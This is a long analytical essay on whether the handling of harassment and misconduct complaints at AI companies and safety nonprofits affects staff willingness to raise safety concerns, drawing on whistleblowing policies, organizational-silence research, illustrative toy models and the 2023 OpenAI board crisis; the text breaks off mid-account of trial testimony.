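# How the handling of misconduct complaints affects dissent in AI safety organizations

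## Misconduct complaints and safety concerns inside AI organizations

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Like any employer, organizations in this field have to handle complaints about how their people treat each other. They also depend more than most employers on staff who will speak up when a system or decision looks dangerous. People disagree about whether an organization that handles a harassment complaint badly also hears less from its staff about dangerous AI.

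A *misconduct claim* is an allegation that someone in an organization broke its rules or the law in how they treated people or handled information or money. Harassment and bullying are the main cases here. A *safety concern* is a worker's warning that the organization's systems, research or decisions may cause serious harm. *Dissent* is broader and covers any open disagreement with an organization's decisions by someone inside it. *Whistleblowing* is reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organization. It includes both emailing a compliance officer and giving a newspaper interview. *Retaliation* is punishing someone for reporting or dissenting, with anything from exclusion to dismissal.

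### The organizations

The most consequential safety staff work at the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test models for dangerous abilities and design safeguards, in a business that also has products to launch. Their position in the company can change. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had spread the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, across existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to one head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Such changes matter here because staff usually raise a safety concern with a manager first.

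Independent nonprofits, most of them small, work on AI safety outside the companies. Some do research, such as METR, which evaluates models, and others campaign for regulation, such as the Future of Life Institute.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI risk a top priority. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's main conferences, and donors close to the movement pay for much nonprofit safety work. Effective altruism organizations supply the AI safety field with people and money, but they are not AI laboratories. CEA has no dangerous AI model for its staff to raise concerns about, so a badly handled complaint there could affect dissent about such models only indirectly, through people who move on to AI organizations and through what the wider community learns about how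 complaints end.

### The route of a misconduct claim

Most AI companies keep their reporting procedures private, or did until recently. In answers collected for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to a public policy, while other companies said theirs was not public or preferred not to answer. OpenAI's procedure is therefore the easiest to trace step by step, but it may not be typical.

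Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an employee can report suspected misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal or compliance teams, or the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that OpenAI opened in April 2024. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigation team. A report that is too vague may go no further, while a serious one may also go to the board's Audit Committee. The investigator gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a company policy. The investigator then takes the findings to human resources and other colleagues who need to know, and after that to "the appropriate manager", to agree on a disciplinary outcome. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the complainant gets an update within 30 days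 of the report. In cases of harassment, discrimination or retaliation, the company may check on the complainant again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

The main policy specifies no standard of proof and provides no appeal. Appeals happen elsewhere. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (2026), a former employee describes a second outside investigation at CEA after she took her complaint to the board.

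Colleagues learn very little about how a complaint is handled. OpenAI restricts information about a report to people who strictly need it, and promises to tell even the complainant only as much about the outcome as privacy and legal duties allow. There are good reasons for this confidentiality, but a team that sees someone complain and then leave will draw conclusions from the departure because it never sees the file. The *chilling effect*, meaning the silence of others who have seen or heard how an organization treated one person, depends on what those others believe happened. Even a fair investigation can therefore discourage dissent if its confidentiality makes it look like a cover-up.

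### The route of a safety concern

Safety concerns normally first come up in everyday conversation about work. For example, a researcher tells a colleague that a test result looks bad, they tell a manager, and someone reruns the test or delays a launch. OpenAI tells its staff that ordinary business channels are often the best place for such concerns, because judging them takes a lot of context. An employee who can't resolve a concern that way, or feels uncomfortable trying, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line.

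Compliance then consults experts in the subject. It may conclude that the right people have already made the decision or are making it. Otherwise, it may pass the concern up to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation". It is meant to establish whether the proper decision makers had enough information, so a researcher who is right about a danger could still be told, correctly, that the process had worked.

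Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, notes that the published policy behind the anonymous channel is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Separate policies cover other kinds of misconduct, and these were not public when AIWI wrote.

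OpenAI's staff may report concerns to any outside authority without telling the company first. These authorities include the California Attorney General, who takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues and of violations of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. Drew notes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both require protections for people who report.

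The law treats going to the press, the last resort, differently from other ways of reporting a concern. OpenAI lists leaking confidential information to the media as an example of misconduct, so a worker who takes a safety concern and supporting documents to a journalist may be accused of misconduct. European law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report did not lead to timely action or when the danger is imminent. Some people resign before speaking publicly. In September 2026, a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic and posted a resignation letter that drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). US lawmakers then called for new rules on AI, BNN Bloomberg reported in *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026).

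### Where the routes meet, and how they differ

At OpenAI, the same Compliance team manages the hotline for both misconduct complaints and safety concerns and oversees their review. Senior executives can end up deciding either kind of case, and the separate audit and safety committees belong to the same board. In a nonprofit of 30 or 50 people, the two processes are usually even less separate, because a chief executive, an operations lead, perhaps a lawyer, and a handful of board members hear everything. An employee who has watched these people handle a harassment complaint has learned something about the people who would receive a safety concern. This overlap is a good reason to suspect that the handling of misconduct complaints affects whether employees raise safety concerns, but it is not evidence that employees actually reason this way.

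A single report can also be both a misconduct complaint and a safety concern, because an intentional breach of OpenAI's AI safety policies counts as misconduct. The same person can also raise safety concerns and be accused of misconduct. KFGO reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a planned release of AI erotica. The company cited sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, it says, broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say the firings have frightened their former colleagues.

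Misconduct complaints still differ greatly from safety concerns. A misconduct complaint is made against a named person, who may lose their job and has a right to respond. Safety concerns are usually about a model or a launch, even if the executive who approved the launch takes them personally.

Confidentiality in a harassment case protects the complainant, the witnesses and the accused, while confidentiality around a safety concern mostly protects trade secrets and security. Colleagues on the project may already know all about the safety dispute.

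Reviewers apply very different tests to misconduct complaints and safety concerns. An employer deciding a harassment case asks whether the alleged conduct happened, commonly on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). There is no agreed threshold for how likely a catastrophe must be before a company should delay a product.

Perhaps the most important difference is timing. Harassment has already happened when someone reports it, and there may be messages and witnesses. A safety concern is often a prediction, and honest experts can interpret the same test results differently. OpenAI asks employees to accept that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable, but a manager who would rather not listen can also use it as a respectable reason to end the discussion.

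### Why staff matter, and what speaking costs them

Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, but they cannot easily see unreleased models, unpublished test results, or a safeguard that a team skipped to meet a deadline. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, six of them anonymous, made this problem central to their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help much because it covers illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them broke no law.

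The situation has improved somewhat since then. SB 53 and the AI Act now exist, and *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by the dismissed researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed in September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. But evaluators still need to know where to look, and employees are often the ones who can tell them.

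Speaking up is risky in this field for reasons that have little to do with any one employer's policy. Perhaps 1,100 people worked full time at dedicated AI safety organizations in 2025, a figure that excludes much university and company research, and many of the organizations had ten staff or fewer. In a team of ten, colleagues can usually soon work out who made an anonymous report, and the reporter may need a job reference from the person it concerns. Nonprofits rely on a small number of funders, so a worker who falls out with one well-connected person may worry about getting grants anywhere. Around San Francisco, and to a lesser degree in Oxford and London, colleagues also share houses, friends and sometimes partners. Losing a job can also threaten foreign workers' immigration status. A worker in the United States on an H-1B visa generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find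 a new sponsor, change status or leave.

At the companies, employees also hold equity, which can make up much of their pay. In 2024, Quartz reported that OpenAI staff who declined to sign strict confidentiality agreements lost their equity. Platformer noted in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that, after press coverage, the company said it was removing some of the more onerous language.

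Written policies only partly offset these harms. AIWI warns that internal policies in the United States rarely give employees rights they can enforce in court. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally made up over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. However, if most people report internally first, they will make up most of the cases whether or not internal reporting is riskier. AIWI also says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employer's whistleblowing policy.

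Shared housing and friendships probably do most to deter people with misconduct claims, who may have to accuse a housemate's friend. Equity and confidentiality agreements do more to deter people with safety concerns. The small field and reliance on a work visa deter both groups, which complicates the inquiry, because an organization could hear few reports of either kind simply because its people can't risk losing their jobs. Some employees do speak up. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a 2026 petition on pacing AI development, though signing with hundreds of others is much safer than complaining alone.

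### The question and four answers

Suppose a company lets a harassment complaint drag on for months, and the complainant resigns. A colleague who is also harassed later decides not to report it. This is *same-type spillover*, the effect of handling one misconduct claim on later misconduct claims. Another colleague, who has never been harassed, notices that a team skipped a test before a launch, remembers how the complaint went, and keeps quiet. This is *cross-type spillover*, the effect of handling misconduct claims on willingness to raise safety concerns. The question is whether cross-type spillover happens in AI safety organizations and how strong it is, and evidence of same-type spillover does not answer it.

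A fall in the number of reported safety concerns may mean only that there is less to be concerned about, so a study needs to assess whether people who have concerns would voice them. Staff may also stop raising safety concerns because the company punished someone for raising one, which is a chilling effect unrelated to how it handles misconduct complaints. Whether the chilling effect comes from such punishment or from the handling of misconduct complaints, the result may be *organizational silence*, a shared habit among staff of withholding concerns because speaking seems useless or dangerous. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which of the two caused it.

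People who have thought about the question give four main answers.

- Mishandled misconduct silences safety concerns, because staff who watch leaders protect themselves in a harassment case expect the same when the subject is a model, and better handling of complaints would therefore bring more concerns to light.
- The two problems are separate, because people judge the safety channel by how it has treated safety concerns.
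- The two problems share a cause, such as leaders who punish bad news of any kind, so they turn up together, but repairing the complaints procedure alone would change little.
- Misconduct procedures can themselves suppress dissent, when managers use them against critics or when staff fear that a blunt argument will end in a complaint.

More than one of these can be true of the same organization. A company could shield a favoured manager from a harassment complaint and later use the same procedure to remove a critic.

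## The view that mishandled misconduct silences safety concerns

The case that mishandling misconduct complaints also discourages staff from raising safety concerns comes from research on universities, hospitals, armed forces and ordinary companies, and almost none of that research mentions AI. People who take this view think it still applies to AI organizations because it describes what staff generally conclude when an organization they depend on treats one of them badly.

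### Betrayal, silence and deaf ears

The American psychologist Jennifer Freyd began using the term *institutional betrayal* in 2008, according to the University of Oregon's *Institutional Betrayal and Institutional Courage*. It means harm that an institution does to people who depend on it by failing to prevent wrongdoing or responding badly to it. Freyd had argued earlier that abuse by someone the victim trusts and needs does more damage than abuse by a stranger. Institutional betrayal extends this argument to employers, churches, universities and armies. Freyd uses *institutional courage* for the opposite response, in which an institution is open and accountable and supports people who report, even when this harms the institution.

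An institution can also betray its members by failing to act. Smith and Freyd, in *Institutional Betrayal*, present a questionnaire on whether an institution made a person's experience hard to report, responded inadequately, covered it up or punished them for reporting it. A betrayal often looks like an isolated mistake to the person who suffers it, and looks systemic only once others learn of similar cases. According to Smith and Freyd, the institutions most at risk have a strong group identity, strict standards for belonging and high prestige, and put their performance or reputation ahead of their members' welfare. Such an institution can treat a person who makes an allegation as someone who never really fitted in.

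Some AI safety organizations fit parts of that description. Staff who believe their employer is helping to prevent a catastrophe have a more respectable reason than most employees to protect its reputation. They may think a scandal would set back work that many lives depend on.

Smith and Freyd note that punishing people who report abuse can make them withdraw their complaints and can discourage later reports. This point covers only reports of abuse, so supporters of the view also need a theory of why silence would spread to safety concerns. They take one from management research.

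In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) try to explain why whole workforces withhold information about problems. They trace the silence to managers, as they explain in a shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*. Many managers fear negative feedback, particularly from subordinates. Some also tacitly believe that employees are self-interested, that senior people know best, and that agreement is healthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves, rarely ask for criticism and get irritated when they receive it. Staff compare notes and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. This belief takes hold more easily among people who resemble each other and whose work is interdependent, as in many small research teams. Morrison and Milliken also associate silence with hierarchies that have many levels, which small research teams don't have.

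Morrison and Milliken suggested that silence can spread from one issue to others once employees believe that speaking up is generally dangerous. This could affect both harassment complaints and warnings about a model, since both are bad news for a manager.

Researchers use a third term, *deaf ear syndrome*, for organizations that have a complaints procedure but still fail to act on harassment complaints. Gutek (1996), in *Sexual Harassment at Work*, described one such academic institution after consulting for it. Hershcovis, Vranjes and colleagues (2026), in *Why workplace harassment persists despite policies*, note that most organizations now have policies and reporting procedures, yet harassment often continues for years. In *Factors influencing the behavior of bystanders to workplace bullying in healthcare*, a healthcare worker recalled telling a manager, along with a colleague, about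 bullying in their unit. The manager replied, "What do you want me to do about it?" Organizations can also fail to listen to concerns that don't involve misconduct. Creese (2024), in *They say they listen but do they really listen*, describes "organisational deafness, disconnect and denial" in how hospitals respond to their doctors.

### The argument and its weak points

Put together, the view has four premises.

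1. Staff learn how the organization treated a misconduct claim.
2. They read that treatment as evidence about its leaders.
3. The same leaders receive safety concerns.
4. Staff who trust those leaders less therefore raise fewer safety concerns.

Staff often know a good deal about how their organization treated a misconduct claim. Harassment is frequently an open secret, according to research described in the University of Calgary's *See no evil, hear no evil, speak no evil* (2021). For *Beyond the Individual* (2026), Rao and Tootell interviewed New Zealand midwives who had experienced bullying. One had watched the organization deal with somebody else's case and concluded, "I'm not safe here. I could never complain". This clearly describes a chilling effect, but the study had only seven volunteers, and Rao and Tootell could not check how the organization had handled the case. Another midwife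 had seen a feared coordinator dismissed after enough complaints.

The main objection is that staff know too little about how complaints are handled, and that much of what they believe is wrong. Human resources departments tend to see keeping a case quiet as a fair compromise between the parties, according to a researcher named Fernando in Canadian HR Reporter's *Sexual harassment victims often 'silenced' by others*. Morrison and Milliken themselves concede that the beliefs staff form together are "biased and often inaccurate". In their example, an employee voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues connect the two events, whether or not they were related, and the story spreads that the company punishes critics.

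Supporters can reply that a false belief silences people as effectively as a true one. That is correct, but it weakens the practical conclusion. If rumours keep people quiet, better handling of complaints may not change that, and an organization that hides a complaint well enough may not silence anyone else.

Employees may treat a mishandled misconduct complaint as evidence about their leaders. Fairness heuristic theory, from social psychology, holds that people who lack information about one kind of fairness rely on whatever fairness information they have. Most employees have never seen their company handle a serious safety concern. If they have seen it handle a harassment complaint, that may be the best evidence they have. Staff of a multinational in Saudi Arabia seem to have reasoned in this general way. In *Weaponizing the Appraisal*, a 2026 study, one employee observed that complaints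 about all kinds of mistreatment went nowhere and concluded that "No one with the power to act is listening".

A badly handled complaint may still reveal little about the people in charge. The investigator may have lacked evidence, or a lawyer may have advised everyone to say nothing. Even managers who seem not to want to hear from staff may have innocent reasons. The University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2019) describes four studies in which managers often failed to ask for employees' ideas because they felt they had little control over their own work. A careful employee would allow for such explanations. An employee may also take little notice of the complaint, since people care more about what a procedure implies for themselves than for others. In-Mind's *Fairness Judgments* illustrates this with an experiment by Lind, Kray and Thompson.

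Freyd's own theory gives another reason to doubt this premise. Smith and Freyd argue that people who depend on an institution may protect the relationship by remaining unaware of its betrayals. A researcher whose visa, shares and friendships all come through one employer depends on it heavily, and might be the least likely to draw an unwelcome conclusion about its leaders. That researcher would then go on raising concerns as before.

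In a small nonprofit, the same leaders handle misconduct complaints and safety concerns. In a large company, the line manager who first hears a safety concern may have had nothing to do with a mishandled harassment complaint, and the worker may trust that manager completely. Leaders can also handle misconduct badly and safety well. A chief executive may dread a harassment lawsuit and still want to know about a dangerous test result, because finding such results is the organization's purpose.

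I expect this premise to matter most when a manager refuses to act on a worker's concern. The worker then has to decide whether to go higher, and the people higher up are more likely to have handled the misconduct claim. If the manager fixes the problem, the worker never has to think about the board.

The best evidence for and against the claim that mishandled misconduct makes staff raise fewer concerns comes from Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. They interviewed 40 full-time employees, recruited from part-time MBA classes at one American university. Thirty-four had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Nearly a quarter said they were definitely not comfortable, in general, taking problems to people above them, which suggests that silence can cover many subjects at once. But another 27 percent could speak to certain people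 or about certain issues, and most of these said they could raise problems with particular tasks or projects but kept quiet about wider organizational matters. An employee like that might stay silent about harassment and still report a failed safety test.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on the kind of safety concern. Reporting a bug in an evaluation raises a task problem, while objecting to a model's release challenges a decision that senior people have made. Of the interviewees, 22.5 percent said they could not raise disagreements with company policies and decisions or with their bosses' positions. So on a plausible version of the view, bug reports will keep coming while objections to launches become rarer. An organization that counted all its safety reports together could easily miss this change.

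Other evidence for this premise is suggestive at best. *Workplace bullying, speak-up climate and perceived patient safety compromise among radiographers* (Ollawa, Lawal and colleagues, 2026) found that British radiographers who reported more bullying also described a worse climate for speaking up, including about patient care. But the survey measured exposure to bullying and collected all its answers at one time, so it cannot isolate the effect of a mishandled complaint.

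Silence inside an organization also doesn't rule out speaking up outside it. Morrison's later review of the field deliberately leaves out external whistleblowing, as Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence* notes, but a worker who has lost faith in the company's leaders might write to a regulator. Mishandled misconduct could then reduce the number of concerns that leaders hear while increasing the number that outsiders hear.

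### Four ways one case could silence other people

Supporters of the view often run several mechanisms together. They are worth separating, because they affect different people and call for different remedies.

Inference about leaders is the least emotional of these mechanisms. A worker learns something unflattering about the people in charge and speaks up less, even without threats or fear. New staff may be especially susceptible. *Primacy Effects in Justice Judgments* describes an experiment in which participants worked on three tasks, hampered by shortages of resources, and a supervisor refused to let them explain their problems on one of the tasks. The refusal affected their judgments of fairness more when it came early, especially among people who identified strongly with the group. A recruit who joined an AI safety organization out of conviction and saw a botched complaint in the first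 month would meet both conditions. Because the worker's silence rests on evidence about leaders, new evidence can reverse it. Morrison and Milliken suggest bringing in new top managers, though they warn that trust is very hard to restore.

Fear of retaliation concerns what will happen to the speaker. Dismissal is only part of it. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 22.5 percent mentioned punishment such as losing a job or a promotion, but 30 percent feared a negative label and 27.5 percent feared damage to relationships. They explain why a label such as "troublemaker" is so costly. Colleagues stop trusting the person and leave them out of discussions. Without information and cooperation the person does worse work, which seems to confirm the label. None of this requires a malicious executive, so replacing the executive might not help. A woman who worked in sales and trading described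 the fear in her firm:

> "I along with other women do not complain about the sexual harassment stuff."

In a small field, people at someone's next job can also learn of the label. Fear also distorts judgment, because frightened people more readily remember whatever confirms the danger. An anonymous channel can reduce this fear, at least in a large team.

Anonymity does nothing for workers who think speaking up is futile, since they may stay silent even if they feel safe. A quarter of the interviewees gave futility as a reason for silence. This belief is much more common in some settings. In *Sexual Harassment and Coercion in German Academia*, 84.6 percent of people who had not reported the most severe kinds of harassment said that reporting would have had no consequences. CIPD's *Employee voice* mentions research finding that a sense of futility inhibits people more than fear does. UNC Executive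 Development's *Employees Have a Voice* describes research in which speaking up and deliberately withholding concerns were only weakly correlated, and speaking up depended on whether people expected to make a difference. A company could therefore sincerely promise protection from retaliation and still hear little more than before. To hear more, it would have to show staff that someone's report had changed something.

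The last mechanism is departure, which can silence concerns even if the remaining staff don't change their minds. SIOP's *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice* notes that employees who think speaking up is pointless may leave. In the 2026 study *Toxic leadership and employee health*, employees whose human resources departments ignored complaints said they could either endure the situation silently or leave. One of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed remembered a problem that everybody knew about but nobody raised, and said that "a lot of people quit."

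If three people on a team of twelve do most of the objecting and two of them resign over a botched complaint, the team will raise far fewer safety concerns, even if the other ten feel exactly as they did before. A staff survey might even show that trust has improved, because the most distrustful people have left. For the same reason, studies that survey only current employees will tend to underestimate how much these resignations reduce dissent. People who have left can still warn the public, but they no longer see new test results.

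### An illustration with invented numbers

The following example uses hypothetical numbers to show what the two sides would have to disagree about.

A worker knows that a team skipped a safety test and is deciding whether to report it. Call the worker's believed chance of fair treatment *q*. Fair treatment would be worth 1 to the worker, unfair treatment would cost 3, and silence is worth 0. The expected value of speaking is then *q* − 3(1 − *q*), so the worker speaks if

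*q* > 3(1 − *q*),

which simplifies to *q* > 0.75.

The worker estimates *q* from experience. The organization treated four of five earlier safety concerns fairly, so *q* = 0.8 and the worker would speak.

Now the organization mishandles a harassment complaint, and the worker hears about it. How much should this count? Let *w* be its weight compared with an unfairly treated safety concern. If *w* is 0, the worker thinks the complaint is irrelevant to safety. If *w* is 1, the worker finds it exactly as informative as seeing the organization mistreat someone who had raised a safety concern. The new estimate is

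*q* = 4/(5 + *w*).

| Weight of the misconduct case (*w*) | Believed chance of fair treatment (*q*) | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | Speaks |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | Speaks |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | Is at the switching point |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | Stays silent |
| 1 | 0.67 | Stays silent |

A small increase in the weight of a mishandled complaint, from 0.25 to 0.5, is enough to keep the worker from reporting the skipped test. Two mishandled complaints with a weight of 0.25 each have the same effect as one with a weight of 0.5, so a worker who would still report concerns after the first may stay silent after the second.

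A mishandled complaint can silence a recruit without silencing a veteran, who has more experience to weigh against it. A veteran who has seen 50 safety concerns, 40 of them treated fairly, also starts with an estimate of 0.8. Even with *w* at 1, a single mishandled complaint lowers that estimate only to 40/51, about 0.78, and the veteran still speaks up.

Good handling can repair the damage, but slowly. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and the organization follows its mishandled complaint with one it handles well. This adds 0.5 to both the fair cases and the total, so *q* becomes 4.5/6, which is exactly 0.75 and still not enough. A second well-handled complaint raises *q* to 0.77. Colleagues also have to hear about these successes, which is unlikely because of confidentiality and because complainants who feel betrayed have more reason to talk than satisfied ones.

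The weight *w* covers only what the worker infers about leaders. Fear would increase the harm from unfair treatment. If that harm rose from 3 to 5, the worker would need *q* to be above 0.83 to speak up, and would stay silent even with *w* at 0. A sense of futility would reduce the benefit of speaking up, and a worker who left the organization would drop out of the example.

Still, much of the dispute is about the size of *w*. Someone who expects staff to generalize from any unfairness will put it well above a third, while someone who thinks staff judge the safety channel by how it has treated safety concerns will put it close to zero. The weight probably also varies between organizations. It could be near 1 in a nonprofit where one director decides everything, and could be much lower in a company of several thousand people, where a researcher may never have met anyone involved in the complaint.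 Someone who puts *w* at 0.1 can accept everything Freyd, Morrison and Milliken say about harassment and still expect the worker to report the skipped test.

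## The views that the two problems are separate or share a cause

On the *separate-problems view*, staff learn almost nothing about safety from a mishandled harassment complaint, so something else must explain why people at AI companies keep quiet about danger. The simplest explanation is that warning about danger carries its own risks, which no personnel procedure can remove. No prominent author seems to defend this view outright, but the demands of AI whistleblowers suggest an argument for it.

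### Contracts, money, law and doubt

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks AI companies to accept four principles. A company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with money or shares an employee has already earned. It would offer a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. It would support open criticism, as long as critics protected trade secrets. And it would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

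None of this concerns harassment, bullying or human resources. Later efforts have taken the same approach, seeking legal protection for people who report concerns, published whistleblowing policies, and independent evaluators with the same access as employees.

The argument behind these demands is roughly that a researcher who voices worries about a model may lose shares and future jobs and get little help from the law, and that a fairer harassment investigation changes none of this. In the earlier worked example, if exit terms raised the worker's loss under unfair treatment from 3 to 30, the worker would stay silent unless fair treatment was about 97 percent likely. A mishandled complaint that lowered the estimate from 80 to 73 percent would therefore make no difference.

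Technical doubt can also keep a researcher quiet, even one with nothing to lose. If a model helps with a dangerous task in one test run out of twenty, the researcher may wonder whether the test was faulty, whether another team already knows, and whether one in twenty is a lot. More test runs and a knowledgeable colleague would help resolve these doubts, but a good harassment investigator would not.

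The letter supports this view less than it first seems to. People writing to companies about AI risk would probably leave out harassment whatever they thought of it. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, so their demands may largely reflect that company's contracts. They also asked for a "culture of open criticism", which requires more than deleting a clause from an agreement.

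Some signatories said they feared retaliation because of "the history of such cases across the industry", which is harder to reconcile with the separate-problems view. They were judging their own risk by what had happened to other people. They probably meant people who had raised safety concerns, but an employee who reasons this way might also consider what happened to a colleague who complained of harassment.

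### Two imaginary companies

A company could plausibly investigate harassment quickly and fairly and still launch models over its testers' objections. Harassment can lead to lawsuits, so even executives who care only about launch dates have a reason to hire competent investigators. Good personnel procedures would keep staff reporting harassment but would not encourage dissent, because staff would learn that safety concerns change nothing and stop raising them.

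In the reverse case, the leaders welcome bad test results and delay launches because of them, but they protect a brilliant team leader who bullies junior staff. If the two problems are separate, junior staff would keep reporting failed tests. That seems plausible for most of the company, but not for the bully's own team, where a junior researcher who finds a flaw has to take it to the bully first. Some of the team will also have left. The separate-problems view therefore works better across a large company than inside a single team.

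If both companies could exist, leaders can handle harassment complaints well and safety concerns badly, or the reverse. That doesn't show that staff think of the two separately. Testing this would require comparing companies with equally poor records on safety concerns, to see whether staff report more dangers at those that handle harassment better.

### One cause for both failures

On the *common-cause view*, the same management faults lead an organization to mishandle misconduct and to ignore or discourage safety concerns. This view, too, is more often implied than argued for. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) covers a report that presented concerns about OpenAI's leadership alongside safety failures there. Problems that occur together may have different causes, so an argument for this view has to explain how the same faults could produce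 both.

Concentrated power is the most obvious candidate for a shared cause. If one executive decides who gets promoted, which complaints go forward and when a model launches, nobody can overrule that executive on any of these decisions. A weak board makes this worse. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information may not hear about harassment or a skipped test, and those who fear losing the chief executive may do nothing even if they find out.

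A belief that the mission excuses harm can mislead even well-meaning people. They may see the bullying of one assistant as minor compared with the future of humanity, or a shortened safety test as minor if the alternative is that a less careful rival builds the technology first. Andrew Marantz, who investigated OpenAI for the New Yorker with Ronan Farrow, suspects that the heads of rival AI companies think somewhat like this. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, he suggests that in their minds "anything is worth doing to win that competition". This is his interpretation of their motives, and the executives might well reject it.

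In statistics, a *confounder* is a factor that influences two things and so makes them look connected. An invented example shows how much it can mislead. Of 200 organizations, half have accountable leaders, whom a board can overrule, and half have unaccountable ones. Misconduct is handled well in 80 of the 100 organizations with accountable leaders and in 20 of the other 100. Staff raise safety concerns freely in 90 percent of the organizations with accountable leaders and 30 percent of the others, whether or not the organization handles misconduct well.

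The table gives the number of organizations where staff raise safety concerns freely.

| Handling of misconduct | Accountable leaders | Unaccountable leaders | All organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 of 100 |
| Bad | 18 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 42 of 100 |

Among organizations with the same kind of leader, the handling of misconduct makes no difference to whether people speak freely. A researcher who knew only the totals, 78 against 42, might wrongly conclude that good handling nearly doubles the number of organizations where people speak freely.

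Suppose a reformer installs an excellent complaints procedure in the 100 organizations that handled misconduct badly, but does not make their leaders more accountable. The number of these organizations where staff speak freely stays at 42, although the reformer expected 78 based on the totals. Making leaders accountable in the 80 organizations where they were not would have raised the number to 90.

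Spillover and a shared cause can also operate together. Suppose mishandling misconduct takes ten percentage points off the share of organizations where staff speak freely, under either kind of leader. Staff would then speak freely in only 32 of the 100 organizations that handle misconduct badly. The gap in the totals would be 46 points, and mishandling would account for 10 of them. Bad complaint handling could therefore correlate strongly with silence about safety even if it had quite a small effect on that silence.

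A study would have to measure the accountability of leadership separately from the handling of complaints. If it treated a mishandled complaint as proof of unaccountable leadership, the common-cause view would be true by definition.

### Why the complaint may still matter

If bad leaders cause both the mishandling of complaints and the suppression of dissent, then a mishandled complaint is good evidence that the leaders are bad. An employee who hears about it and goes quiet has reasoned correctly, because speaking up was already dangerous and the employee learned this from how the complaint was handled. A shared cause therefore doesn't rule out spillover between the two problems, and it gives employees a better reason to generalize from one to the other.

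A new, fair complaints procedure might therefore harm employees of an organization with bad leaders by winning their trust. They might raise more safety concerns for a while, until the leaders punished someone for raising one.

Staff may also learn nothing new from the mishandling of a complaint. In a nonprofit of ten people, everyone has already seen how the director behaves after losing an argument, and some may have stopped disagreeing openly long before anyone complained.

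Timing can help separate the two explanations. If the complaint itself matters, willingness to raise safety concerns should fall after the complaint becomes known, and most among people who heard about it. If only leadership matters, willingness should have been low all along.

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 is a useful case because the same witnesses complained about how a leader treated people and how he handled a safety check. The allegations concerned his honesty with directors and his treatment of senior executives, so they were misconduct claims in the broad sense, though none was about harassment.

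On November 17 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The directors' public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Most of the detail came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that the decision began when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, confided in her. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, with "no one single cause". Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. 97.9 WEVE reported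 that the memo was 52 pages long.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things and undermined her in her job (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). On safety, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed this had been true, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

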